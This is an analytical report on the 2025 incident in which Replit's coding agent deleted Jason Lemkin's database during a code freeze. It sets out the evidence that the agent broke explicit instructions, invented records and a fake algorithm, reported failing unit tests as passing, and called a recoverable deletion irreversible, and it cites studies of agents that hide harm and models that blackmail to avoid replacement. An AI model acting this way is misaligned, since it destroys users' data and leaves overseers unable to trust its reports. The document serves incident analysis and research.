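# Replit Agent's false statements and fabricated data in the SaaStr incident

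## What happened between Lemkin and Replit's agent in July 2025?

In July 2025 Replit Agent, an AI system that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the database behind an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was making with it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. He had been posting about the project on X almost every day, so the public could follow the deletion, his questioning of the agent afterwards, and his complaints that it had invented people and test results. Lemkin got the data back, and Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion about two days after it happened and called it unacceptable.

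Lemkin founded SaaStr, a business that runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs who want to sell software by subscription ("software as a service", or SaaS). He is also the lead seed-stage investor at SaaStr Fund, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Fortune's report opened by incorrectly calling the project a software engineer's experiment. Lemkin is an investor and not a professional developer, as Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reports. This matters a little here because a working engineer would probably have asked early on which database the agent was writing to.

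Masad and the designer Haya Odeh founded Replit in 2016 as a website where beginners could run code in a browser. Now the user types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the app, according to Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*. Replit also hosts the app's database, and the agent can run commands on it. Building software by telling an AI what you want, while reading little or none of the code, is known as vibe coding. Replit's website billed the company as "the safest place for vibe coding".

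The agent used language models from the AI company Anthropic. The Stack names Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both new at the time. *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the German technology site heise, adds that Lemkin had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet, for cost and performance, by the time the agent was answering his questions about the deletion. So Sonnet 4 may well have produced the deletion command, but nobody has shown that it did.

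### The app

Lemkin's first account of Replit was very enthusiastic. In SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future, But Roll Your Own?* he described building a prototype in a few hours and the "pure dopamine hit" of putting it online. He then began a second project, which he meant to be a product that companies would pay for. After two and a half days and $200, he guessed that it was 5 to 10 percent finished.

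Sources describe the product slightly differently. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, a later write-up of a workshop Lemkin gave, describes a matchmaking platform for founders and VPs that would draw on SaaStr's own contacts. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a news story about Masad's side of the affair, which describes a front end (the screens a user sees) for a database of business contacts. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since the matching algorithm was built on those contacts. Lemkin later said the algorithm had grown too complex for him to debug.

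The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's tally of $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and more than $200 on the day before he posted. At that rate, he expected to pay about $8,000 a month. He wrote that he was "not even mad about it".

There were warnings that week. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a day-by-day account of Lemkin's posts on a security company's blog, dates the start of the build to 10 July. By 13 July Lemkin was reporting that the agent had overwritten the app's database without asking. By 15 July he was isolating each day's changes so that he could not lose earlier progress. He was also finding records of people who did not exist. Developers routinely fill a half-built app with placeholder data to test it, which is harmless as long as everyone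 knows which records are invented. On 17 July, by TechTarget's dating, he posted that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", and that the worst of it concerned a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program behaves as intended.

### The deletion

By then Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. A software company normally enforces a freeze with permissions, so the system blocks changes no matter who attempts them. Lemkin's freeze consisted only of written instructions, part of them in a project file called replit.md. According to heise, a directive in that file prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a line in capitals from the screenshots, "NO MORE CHANGES", followed by the same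 condition about permission. The agent could read these instructions, but it could still run any command it had been able to run the day before.

It is unclear how often Lemkin repeated his warnings to the agent. According to SaaStr's later article on the incident, he warned it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes during the freeze. The Register quotes the same number from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, but in a passage about the agent filling a database with fictional people. The eleven warnings may all have been about one of these issues, or they may be the total for both.

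The other half of the problem was that Replit at that time gave an app a single database for both development and production. A production database holds the live data that an app's real users depend on, and developers ordinarily keep it separate from the copy they experiment on. With only one database, a command that the agent ran while developing the app acted directly on the live records. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" in its article and admitted that the shared database had come as a surprise.

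Lemkin returned to the project late on 17 July or early on 18 July and found the database empty. He posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. He then questioned the agent, which replied that it had run a database command, npm run db:push, without permission. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which can destroy data. He put screenshots of the replies on X, under a post saying that Replit had gone rogue during a code freeze. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies. Those figures first appeared in the agent's replies, which are not the best source, but SaaStr repeated them after the recovery, when Lemkin could see the records again.

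Press reports disagree on the day numbers. If 10 July was Day 1, then 17 July was Day 8 and 18 July was Day 9. This count matches TechTarget, which dates Day 4 to 13 July, and Tom's Hardware, which puts the discovery on Day 9. The Register dates a "Day 7" post to 17 July, which is one day off. Runtime reports that Lemkin told the story on Thursday evening, 17 July, but his main post is dated 18 July, probably because Thursday evening in California is already Friday in universal time. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses 18 July, which is the sensible date to cite. However, that is the date of the discovery, and nobody has published when the command ran.

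The database seems to have been a production database in the technical sense that it was the one live database behind the app and held real business records, though no customers were relying on it yet. Sources describe it differently. The Stack thought "production" was a "rather grand" word for what it took to be a quickly made pet project, and heise reports Lemkin as saying that the data was real but the app was a demo. According to Runtime, no actual user data was harmed. Masad, however, used the words "production database" in his own reply.

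Recovering the records required a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. Replit saves these states, called checkpoints, as work goes on, and according to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* each one includes the contents of the database as well as the code. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback could not work in his case, but on 19 July he posted that it had worked. Later accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune says Lemkin did it "manually", while the story quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's post deserves the most weight because it is the earliest of these accounts and the data was his.

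Some reports also overstate what stayed lost. heise writes that the deletion cost Lemkin around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr and TechTarget give roughly that figure for all the time he had spent vibe coding by then. Most of that work presumably survived, since the database was restored.

Lemkin went back to Replit on 19 July, in a worse mood. The next day he tried again to freeze the code, and posted that vibe-coding apps have no way to enforce a freeze. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds after that post. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete the database, and concluded that the service was not ready for the non-programmers it was marketed to.

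### Replit's reply and repairs

Masad had already contacted Lemkin privately. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying that he did so on Friday morning, 18 July, as soon as he saw the posts. His public reply on X is dated 20 July. Runtime says he posted it on Saturday, which would be the 19th, but Sunday the 20th is more likely because the reply promised "more tomorrow" and Replit launched its main repair on Monday.

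In his reply, Masad acknowledged that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and said this "should never be possible". He wrote that his team had worked through the weekend and had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Staging environments, where developers can test a release before it goes live, would follow. He said Replit kept backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. The agent had been wrong about this, he explained, because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and he promised a fix. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk. NDTV quotes the end of the post, where he promised to refund Lemkin and "conduct a postmortem" to determine exactly what had happened. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin replied, "Mega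 improvements - love it!"

Replit released separate development and live databases in beta on Monday 21 July, first for new apps, with other users to follow. It described the earlier setup in two slightly different ways. In the opening lines of its announcement, reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit said that apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that separation had always been possible but that the developer had to configure it by hand. Both can be true, since a programmer could have set up a second database, but someone who had come to Replit because he did not program would hardly have known to do so.

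Replit later released the planning mode as Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses and outlines work without touching the code. In its article, SaaStr welcomed the idea but correctly noted that it does not enforce a freeze, because once the user leaves the mode, only instructions stop the agent from changing code. The live data has firmer protection. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

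### The public record

Almost everything above comes from Lemkin and Masad. Lemkin supplied his posts on X with their screenshots, the LinkedIn video, podcast and press interviews, and SaaStr's articles. Masad supplied his posts and an interview, and Replit added the spokesperson's statement and some product announcements. Most of the press reports quote this material, so a detail that appears in many articles has not necessarily been independently confirmed.

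Lemkin and Masad agree that the agent deleted the data and that the data was recoverable. Masad had every reason to deny the deletion if he could, so his agreement is strong evidence that it happened. His reply, as quoted in the press, does not address the invented people or the false test results, and the evidence for those is Lemkin's word and the screenshots he chose to post. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events. This matters because a language model's replies depend heavily on what the user has just typed, and a screenshot of an answer is hard to interpret without the questions that led up to it.

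Lemkin's later retellings are less precise than his July posts, which are the better source for wording and dates. The workshop write-up presents what it calls the exact message he received from the agent, but the wording differs from the message that heise took from the screenshots. The write-up also describes him spending a month on the project, while the posts show nine days.

Masad's confirmation shows that Lemkin did not make up the main event, though he did have an audience to entertain, and The Stack wondered at the time whether he was "trolling for engagement". He also does not seem to have been pursuing a grudge. Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects, but he kept using it, and in SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025) he describes giving a talk at Replit about the more than ten apps he had since built with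 it.

Replit does not appear to have published a postmortem, which could have settled much of this, since the company presumably held logs of what the agent ran and when. The closest substitute is its blog post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which mentions Lemkin's case by name. According to its published summary, the post is 589 words long and covers checkpoints, the separate databases, the agent's better use of documentation and the planning mode, which had not yet been released.

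## What did the agent fabricate, and when?

Lemkin complained of five fabrications: a database of about 4,000 people who did not exist, an algorithm that only seemed to work, false reports about the state of the app, unit tests that the agent wrongly reported as passing, and an apology letter that left out the worst facts. He made most of these complaints before he found the database empty. The agent invented the people before the deletion, although many later accounts say it did so to hide the deletion.

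### The invented people

Lemkin gave the figure of 4,000 in spoken remarks. The Register took it from a video he posted on LinkedIn, and Business Insider took it from an episode of 20VC, a venture capital podcast. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) calls the invented people "users", but the app had no customers yet. They were more likely profiles or contacts for a matchmaking platform to match.

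By day four, the agent had added nonexistent people to the system and begun overwriting the company's actual database with fake entries, according to Gil's Gizmodo report, *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Day four was 13 or 14 July, depending on where the count starts.

The overwriting of real records matters more than the number of fake ones. A developer can quickly delete a few thousand extra entries from a half-built app, but writing fake entries over real ones destroys data, and the app had only one database. None of these reports gives the number of real records Lemkin lost this way or explains how he noticed. The app drew on SaaStr's own contacts, so he may have noticed that he didn't recognise the names.

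The 4,000 fabricated people were separate from the executives and companies that the agent later deleted, which were real. The agent's count of what it deleted is too small to include them. Lemkin may have already removed them, or they may have been in a separate table that the agent didn't count.

### The parallel algorithm

According to Gil, by day four the agent had also created what Lemkin called a "fake algo", a second algorithm that ran in parallel and made the system look functional. Gil does not name the feature, but it was most likely the matching of founders with executives. A real matching algorithm would compare two people's details, score how well they fit and return a ranked list. A fake one could return random scores, or the same list every time, and the screen would look just as good. Someone who wasn't reading the code would notice the problem only if they already knew the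 right answers.

Programmers deliberately write stand-ins like this, called stubs, so they can build an app's screens before the calculation behind them is ready. A stub becomes misleading when nobody tells the person in charge that it is one. Lemkin does not seem to have published the code, so it is hard to know how fake the algorithm was. It may have computed nothing, or it may have been a cruder method that did some real matching (on job titles alone, say), which an annoyed user could also fairly call fake.

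### The false reports and the unit tests

On 17 July Lemkin posted that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". heise describes one of the reports, on the system's performance, which falsely stated that almost everything was working. Gil writes that on day 7 the agent called its behaviour "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing something Lemkin had "explicitly" told it not to do. Day 7 was 16 or 17 July, so this admission came before the better-known one about the deletion.

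Lemkin returned to the unit test, his worst complaint of 17 July, in the next day's thread announcing the deletion. California Insider quotes him as writing that the agent "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed". He said he caught this when the app's batch processing failed and he pushed the agent to explain why. Batch processing means running one operation over many records in a single job, such as computing matches for everybody in the database. The word "again" suggests a second false test result, although he may have been retelling the first one for the thread's many new readers.

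The failed batch job does not by itself show that the agent had misreported the tests. A unit test usually relies on a few made-up inputs, so it can pass even if a job over thousands of real records breaks because some of them have an empty field or a strange date. The failure gave Lemkin a reason to ask, and the agent's answer apparently convinced him that it had misreported the tests.

The posts quoted in the press also don't show what was false. The agent could have reported a pass without running the tests, or run them, seen them fail and reported a pass anyway. It could also have written tests that couldn't fail, in which case the reported pass would have been true but would have shown nothing about whether the code worked. A programmer would want to know which happened, because each problem has a different remedy.

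### The apology letter

Lemkin then asked the agent to write a letter of apology. According to California Insider, it wrote one and sent it to Replit's team. Lemkin said the letter "was full of half truths, too", and that the agent "hid the worst facts in the first apology letter". The word "first" implies there was at least one more.

The article mentions the letter after the complaints of 17 July but does not date it. That placement makes it look like an apology for the fake data and test results, not for the deletion. The article neither prints the letter nor names the missing facts, so readers cannot compare it with what happened. Lemkin's charge about the letter is also weaker than his others, because he accused the agent of omitting and softening facts, as many human apologies do, but not of inventing any.

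### The people came before the deletion

The podcast gives the firmest date. The episode page, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), is dated 17 July, and 20VC (2025) uploaded the video to YouTube at 13:59 UTC that day, just before 7 a.m. in California. The speakers discuss the sale of Windsurf, an AI coding company, to its rival Cognition. SaaStr's write-up of the episode puts the sale on the preceding Monday, so they must have recorded the episode between 14 July and the early hours of 17 July.

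Lemkin found the database empty no earlier than late on 17 July, and he assumed the data had gone since his last session. So if Business Insider is right about where the remark comes from, he was already talking about the 4,000 invented people before the deletion.

SaaStr's write-up complicates this in two ways. It does not mention the 4,000 people, so the link between the figure and the podcast depends on Business Insider. It also lists, among the faults of AI coding tools, that the AI "lied" and deleted Lemkin's entire database. Read literally, that would put a deletion before the recording. But the write-up is undated, and the line about the database is SaaStr's summary, not a quotation. SaaStr may have written it after 18 July, or the line may refer to the overwriting that Lemkin had reported on 13 July. The write-up quotes him on the agent overwriting his code "all weekend long", which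 fits the weekend of 12 and 13 July. On 17 July he also called a unit test the worst of his problems, which he probably would not have done if he had already lost the whole database.

The other sources support this order even without the podcast. Gil and Rebholz both report that the app contained invented people by the middle of that week, and TechTarget dates the fake data, the fake reports and the unit test to 17 July, before the posts about the deletion.

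The claim that the agent filled the database with 4,000 fake people to disguise the loss also conflicts with how Lemkin discovered it. He opened the project and found nothing in the database, and heise quotes the agent's own output as "the database appears empty".

### How the cover-up version spread

The idea that the agent used fake data to cover up the database deletion probably comes from Lemkin's own wording. On 17 July he wrote that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data, and on 18 July that it had deleted the database and "hid and lied about it". Anyone reading the two posts together a few days later could easily merge the two claims.

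The layout of the news stories encouraged this. The Register reported the deletion first and mentioned the fictional people near the end, as one of several "other errors" from the LinkedIn video. The Economic Times mentioned the deletion and then the 4,000 users in its headline. Neither outlet claimed that one was meant to hide the other, and The Economic Times correctly reported that the false reports and test results concealed bugs.

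By 26 July, accounts had merged the two. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that the agent had tried to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data, and attributed the claim to Lemkin. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, also states that the agent "fabricated data to cover up the error". The entry's text, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data by 19 July.

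The mistake has since appeared in research. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate how insurers might assess losses that AI systems cause. They write that the agent generated about 4,000 fabricated records "apparently in the same incident", in operations that "appear to have masked the deletion". Although hedged, this account would leave readers thinking the agent was far more calculating than it was. The error doesn't affect the paper's main result. They give the case the lowest score for control because the agent could reach live data despite the freeze, which is true regardless of when it created the fake people.

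The AI Incident Database's summary lists the fabricated test results and the fake data alongside the deletion and does not mistakenly present them as a response to it.

According to SaaStr's account of Lemkin's return to 20VC after the incident, he said that when a user keeps asking Claude for the same thing, it tries the first time, "begins to cheat" the second time, and "goes off the rails and makes stuff up" the third time. By this explanation, the agent produced the fake people and the fake algorithm because he insisted on features that did not work, not because it was hiding a deletion. This is a user's rule of thumb after ten days of heavy use, but it fits the dates.

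### "Eleven times in ALL CAPS"

Sources also differ on what the eleven warnings were about. The Register links them to the fictional people, while SaaStr's article on the incident, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, links them to the code freeze and does not mention the 4,000 people. The Economic Times, which drew on the same LinkedIn video as The Register, reports that the agent ignored eleven instructions not to change code.

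The video is the earliest of these, and it was probably a clip from the podcast or something Lemkin recorded around the same time. In The Economic Times' quotations from it, he mentions 80 hours of vibe coding and says that the agent was lying to him "all weekend" and "finally admitted it lied on purpose". SaaStr's write-up of the podcast contains all three statements in nearly the same words. This match suggests that "a weekend of vibe hacking" in The Register's report means the weekend of 12 and 13 July, although readers would naturally have assumed it meant 19 and 20 July because the report appeared just after that weekend.

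If so, Lemkin had counted his eleven warnings before the deletion, so they cannot be eleven orders to respect the freeze that the agent broke when it wiped the database. Most likely he was telling it to stop changing things without asking, which could include both the code and the invented records, since he complained on the podcast that it overwrote his work "on its own". SaaStr's article may use "freeze" loosely for all such orders, as it refers to "freeze periods". It also switches between "our" database and "his", which suggests that the writer was working partly from other people's reports. The safest claim to cite is that Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to do something it then did.

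### What the screenshots support

The screenshots the press describes mostly show text the agent wrote in the chat, so they are good evidence that it wrote those words. The false performance report is the best supported of the fabrications because the report was itself text, and heise notes that Lemkin backed up his statements with screenshots. Even here, only Lemkin could see that the systems were in fact broken. The evidence about the unit tests is somewhat weaker. A message that the tests passed shows what the agent reported, but checking it requires the output of the test run, which the coverage does not mention.

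In the press coverage, Lemkin is the only source for the claims about the 4,000 people and the parallel algorithm. His account is fairly credible. He complained about invented people days before the scandal, and that same week he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, so he was not building a case against the company. But he was not reading the code, and he judged what was fake and why partly from the agent's replies to his angry questions, which, as The Stack noted, he did not post in full.

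Leung and colleagues list the records an insurer would want in a case like this, including the prompts, the traces of what the agent executed and the log of database operations. They give the incident two points out of three for evidence because such records seem to exist. That score is generous for the fabrications, since neither Replit nor Lemkin appears to have published any of these records. A database log would show when the 4,000 fabricated records were added, which command created them and whether they replaced anything.

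The log might also show whether the agent ever labelled the invented people as placeholder data, which is the largest gap. The label could have been a line in the chat, a comment in the code, a file named "seed" (the usual term for starter data) or email addresses at example.com. Lemkin would probably have seen only the chat message. So the agent may have passed the records off as real, or it may have labelled them somewhere a programmer would have looked but Lemkin did not. If Gil is right that the agent wrote the invented records over real entries, a label would not excuse that.

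## How reliable was the agent's own account of the deletion and the recovery?

The agent correctly said that it had deleted live data, but it was wrong that the data could not be recovered. Nobody can check what it wrote about its motives. Its description of the deletion is also less reliable than most of the coverage suggests, because it described the database as empty before it ran the command it blamed for emptying it.

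### The rollback claim

The agent made several false claims to Lemkin about recovering the database. In the post that The Register quotes, Lemkin wrote that it had assured him Replit's rollback did not cover databases, and had told him recovery was impossible in his case because it had "destroyed all database versions". heise adds that it told him no automatic backups existed.

Anyone can look up whether Replit's rollback feature covers databases, but the agent would have had to look at the project's saved checkpoints to know whether an older copy of this database survived. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if Replit never saved versions of a database, the agent had none to destroy.

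Masad blamed the agent's wrong answer about rollback on its lack of access to internal documentation, and SaaStr accepted this explanation. The Stack was more critical of Lemkin. It found that Replit's public quick-start guide said that rollback discards all later changes, including "any database changes", so he could have looked up the right answer himself.

Masad and The Stack can both be right. A language model can get a fact from its training text or from its current input, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation, the project's files and the output of commands. A page on Replit's website helps only if the model learned it in training or Replit's software adds it to the conversation. Torsten Volk, an analyst, told TechTarget that the model "does not know what it doesn't know". It can answer fluently without the page because it produces a likely continuation of the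 text, and nothing in that process reliably stops it when the relevant fact is missing.

Developers usually roll back code with a version-control system such as Git, which does not affect the database, and a deleted table is normally lost unless somebody made a backup. So the agent may have given Lemkin advice that would have been sound on another platform. This seems to me the best explanation of what it told him about the rollback feature, but it does not explain the agent's claim that versions had been destroyed. The agent could not have learned from a manual whether this project's checkpoints had survived, and none of the coverage mentions it checking.

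Several outlets repeated the false claim that the deletion was irreversible. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this, but these "logs" appear to have been the chat replies in Lemkin's screenshots. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features that could have recovered the project.

### Who got the data back

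The Register dates Lemkin's post about the recovery to 19 July, but the copy embedded by LatestLY is dated 18 July, the day he announced the deletion. Time zones could explain the difference. Either way, he believed for a day or so that the data was lost.

Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", but not who had started it. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and performed it himself. If he did so by pressing Replit's button, that would fit both the "manual" recovery in Fortune and Masad's one-click restore. Replit may still have helped, since Masad had contacted Lemkin on 18 July and presumably mentioned the button. That might be why one news story credits the company.

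Lemkin's development environment used the same database as his live app, which exposed the live records but probably also made them easy to restore. The quick-start guide described rollback as affecting the "entire development environment". Replit now separates the development and production databases, and its *Data recovery* page describes a checkpoint rollback for the first and a point-in-time restore for the second. A claim that checkpoint rollback cannot restore live data would therefore be more accurate now than at the time of the incident.

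Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he "would have challenged that" when the agent told him about the deletion, and would have discovered the mistake. The deletion did happen, so he presumably meant the claim that the data could not be recovered. The remark also suggests that he believed the agent at first, which makes Vanlightly's version a little flattering.

Challenging an agent's report can lead it to retract a false claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 false or unsupported claims, all from exchanges in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then conceded. Because the paper includes only successful challenges, it cannot show how often challenges fail. An agent may also retract a true claim under pressure, so Lemkin would have done better to open the list of checkpoints.

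### The confession

Press reports tend to combine the agent's admissions, but their order matters. In what seems to be the earliest message, quoted by Hackaday, the agent reported the loss without taking the blame for it. It wrote that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, that the database now appeared empty, and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data".

In the message that 80 Level quotes, the agent took the blame. It wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool that compares the database's structure with the code, reported "No changes detected".

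Taken at face value, the agent's account cannot explain how the data disappeared. The database already looked empty when the agent ran the command, and a push that finds no differences ordinarily changes nothing. 80 Level also quotes the agent recalling Lemkin's immediate reaction, which included "Stop" and "You didn't even ask". That suggests he was there when it ran the command, but in his first post about the loss he assumed that the data had disappeared since his previous session.

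So an earlier command may have emptied the tables before the push he objected to. Or the first queries may have come back empty for an unrelated reason, such as a bad connection, and the push may then have deleted the data despite what Drizzle had reported. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but his reply, as quoted in the press, does not name the command. SaaStr's article nonetheless repeats the agent's version, including its claim that it panicked.

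The table sets the agent's main statements against the records that could confirm them.

| What the agent wrote | What could settle it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production data | Database logs | Masad confirmed it |
| It ran npm run db:push | Command history | The agent's word |
| Queries came back empty beforehand | Query log | The agent's word |
| It broke an explicit instruction | replit.md and the full chat | Lemkin agrees |
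| Rollback was impossible | Saved checkpoints | Rollback worked |
| It destroyed months of work | Project history | Lemkin's posts cover about nine days |
| It panicked | No known record | The agent's word |
| The damage rated 95 out of 100 | No known record | The agent's opinion |

The clearest error in the confession is the phrase "months of work", since Lemkin had started the app little more than a week earlier. The model probably produced the phrase because people often write something similar when apologising for a wiped database.

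Some of the rest of the agent's account came from Lemkin's questions. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already included the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the agent affirmed all three. A "yes" to a question like that is weak evidence, particularly from a model that companies train to be agreeable. Lemkin also prompted the score of 95 by asking for a number out of 100, though neither he nor the agent had defined the scale. If the agent was still treating the data as unrecoverable, it was also rating a worse accident than the one that had happened.

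"Panicked" might still be a fair description of the agent's behaviour if the logs showed some empty queries and then a hasty command with no check in between. That would not mean that a state of alarm in the model caused the command. The model that wrote the explanation may also not have been the one that acted, since Lemkin seems to have switched from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 by the time he was asking questions. In that case, "I panicked" was Sonnet's guess, based on the text of the conversation, about something Opus had done.

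### How well models explain themselves

A model can also be wrong about its own workings even when nobody has swapped it for another model. In 2025 Anthropic published an interpretability study (research into the computations inside a model) that traced which internal features contributed to Claude's answer when it added 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. But when they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

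The researchers suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had found its own way of doing it. The agent's description of "panic" could have a similar origin, since people who break things at work often write that they panicked. One sum is a narrow test, though, and an agent has often written down some of its reasoning before it runs a command, so it can reread that reasoning later.

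An agent can reread its list of commands, which may make its actions easier to report accurately than its reasons. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or running a command). A report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable in a summary. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

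In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as offline simulations and ran current models through them. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of the 136 sessions where it caused harm, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The models wrote these messages at the end of a task, not in reply to an angry user, so the findings bear more on the Replit agent's early remark that "something" had cleared the data than on the confession that followed.

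One of the simulations was based on Lemkin's case. A user asked the agent, which was under a code freeze, to repair the executive search in a demo app. The project's tests used the live database and recreated the executives table on every run, so an agent that ran them to check its repair deleted 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database. The models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

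An agent could delete a database this way without panicking, if it checked its work without noticing which database the tests used. This may not be what happened to Lemkin. His agent attributed the deletion to db:push, not a test run, the simulation used newer models, and Wang and colleagues had to build it from public reports without Replit's logs. It is still a plausible alternative, because Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that a unit test would leave the database unchanged.

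### The PocketOS confession

Another agent later deleted a live database at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms and was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent to explain itself and announced its written confession in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

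Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints the confession of Cursor's agent at length, and it is more specific than anything quoted from Lemkin's agent. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a storage volume would affect only the staging (test) environment. It also wrote that it had not checked whether the live system used the same volume and had not read the documentation of Railway, the hosting company.

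Outsiders can check part of this because Railway published its own account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, includes the request that reached Railway's servers, a volumeDelete command with a valid access token. The request confirms what the agent did, but whether the agent had "guessed" anything beforehand is as hard to check as whether Lemkin's agent panicked.

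The confession also left out important causes, so fixing only the faults the agent admitted to would not have been enough. The text in Gizmodo does not mention that the token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, or that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

Lemkin's agent also wrongly called the deletion irreversible. In the Railway case, Crane similarly reported that the backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable on screen, and Railway recovered the data. Crane's error was more understandable than the agent's because Railway's interface had misled him.

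The user seems to have supplied some of the agent's language here too. Crane's instructions apparently included an order, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess. The agent quoted the order and then described the guesses it had made. Gizmodo's writer doubted that anyone should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately, and thought such a forceful confession would make a user worry that the mistake was really their own.

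### What the records could show

Leung and colleagues argue that an independent reviewer of an insurance claim should be able to reconstruct the loss "without relying on the insured's memory or narrative". The same rule should apply to an agent's narrative. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues similarly use software that inspects the database after each session and disregards the agent's report. They look for causes by changing one element and rerunning the session.

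In Lemkin's case, the database log would show when the tables became empty, and the command history would show whether db:push ran before or after that. The checkpoints would show what data the tables had held.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) assesses how much of the agent's decision an outsider can recover from the public record. It rates the action as fully recoverable and the resulting state of the data as partly recoverable. It finds no evidence of which policy the agent was working under, and classes the model's reasoning as opaque, meaning that it existed in some form but outsiders cannot inspect it.

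The rating for the action is generous. Solozobov worked from four fragments reconstructed from public reporting, mainly the OECD's entry on the incident. One fragment contains a DROP DATABASE command, but Lemkin's screenshots show a different command. The screenshots also quote the instruction the agent broke, which would supply some of the missing policy.

The finding about reasoning is more secure, because the screenshots contain only explanations that the agent wrote afterwards. Replit's logs might not fill this gap, since Solozobov found the same one in demonstration records from six widely used systems for running or monitoring agents. At best, the logs would include what the model wrote just before it ran the command, which would be better evidence of its reasons than its later answers to Lemkin.

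## Did the agent lie, or was it wrong in some other way?

The agent probably didn't lie, if a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Its claim that rollback was impossible looks like a mistake, and too little information is public to judge whether the invented people were a lie. The false reports about unit tests come closest to lies, because the agent may have had the failing results in its input when it wrote that the tests had passed.

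People have explained the agent's conduct in four ways: it meant to deceive, it made errors, its training had taught it to make work look finished, or Lemkin trusted it too much. More than one of these explanations can be true. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) lists hallucination, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) and dishonesty as separate failings of language models, and one agent could show all three in a week.

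### Deliberate deception

Lemkin at first took the harshest view, saying the agent had admitted that it "lied on purpose". Several publications also described lying in their headlines. The Register wrote that Replit "told fibs galore", and Cybernews wrote that the tool "lies to cover its tracks". TechTarget compared the case with a report Anthropic published a month earlier, in which language models in simulated companies blackmailed officials and leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

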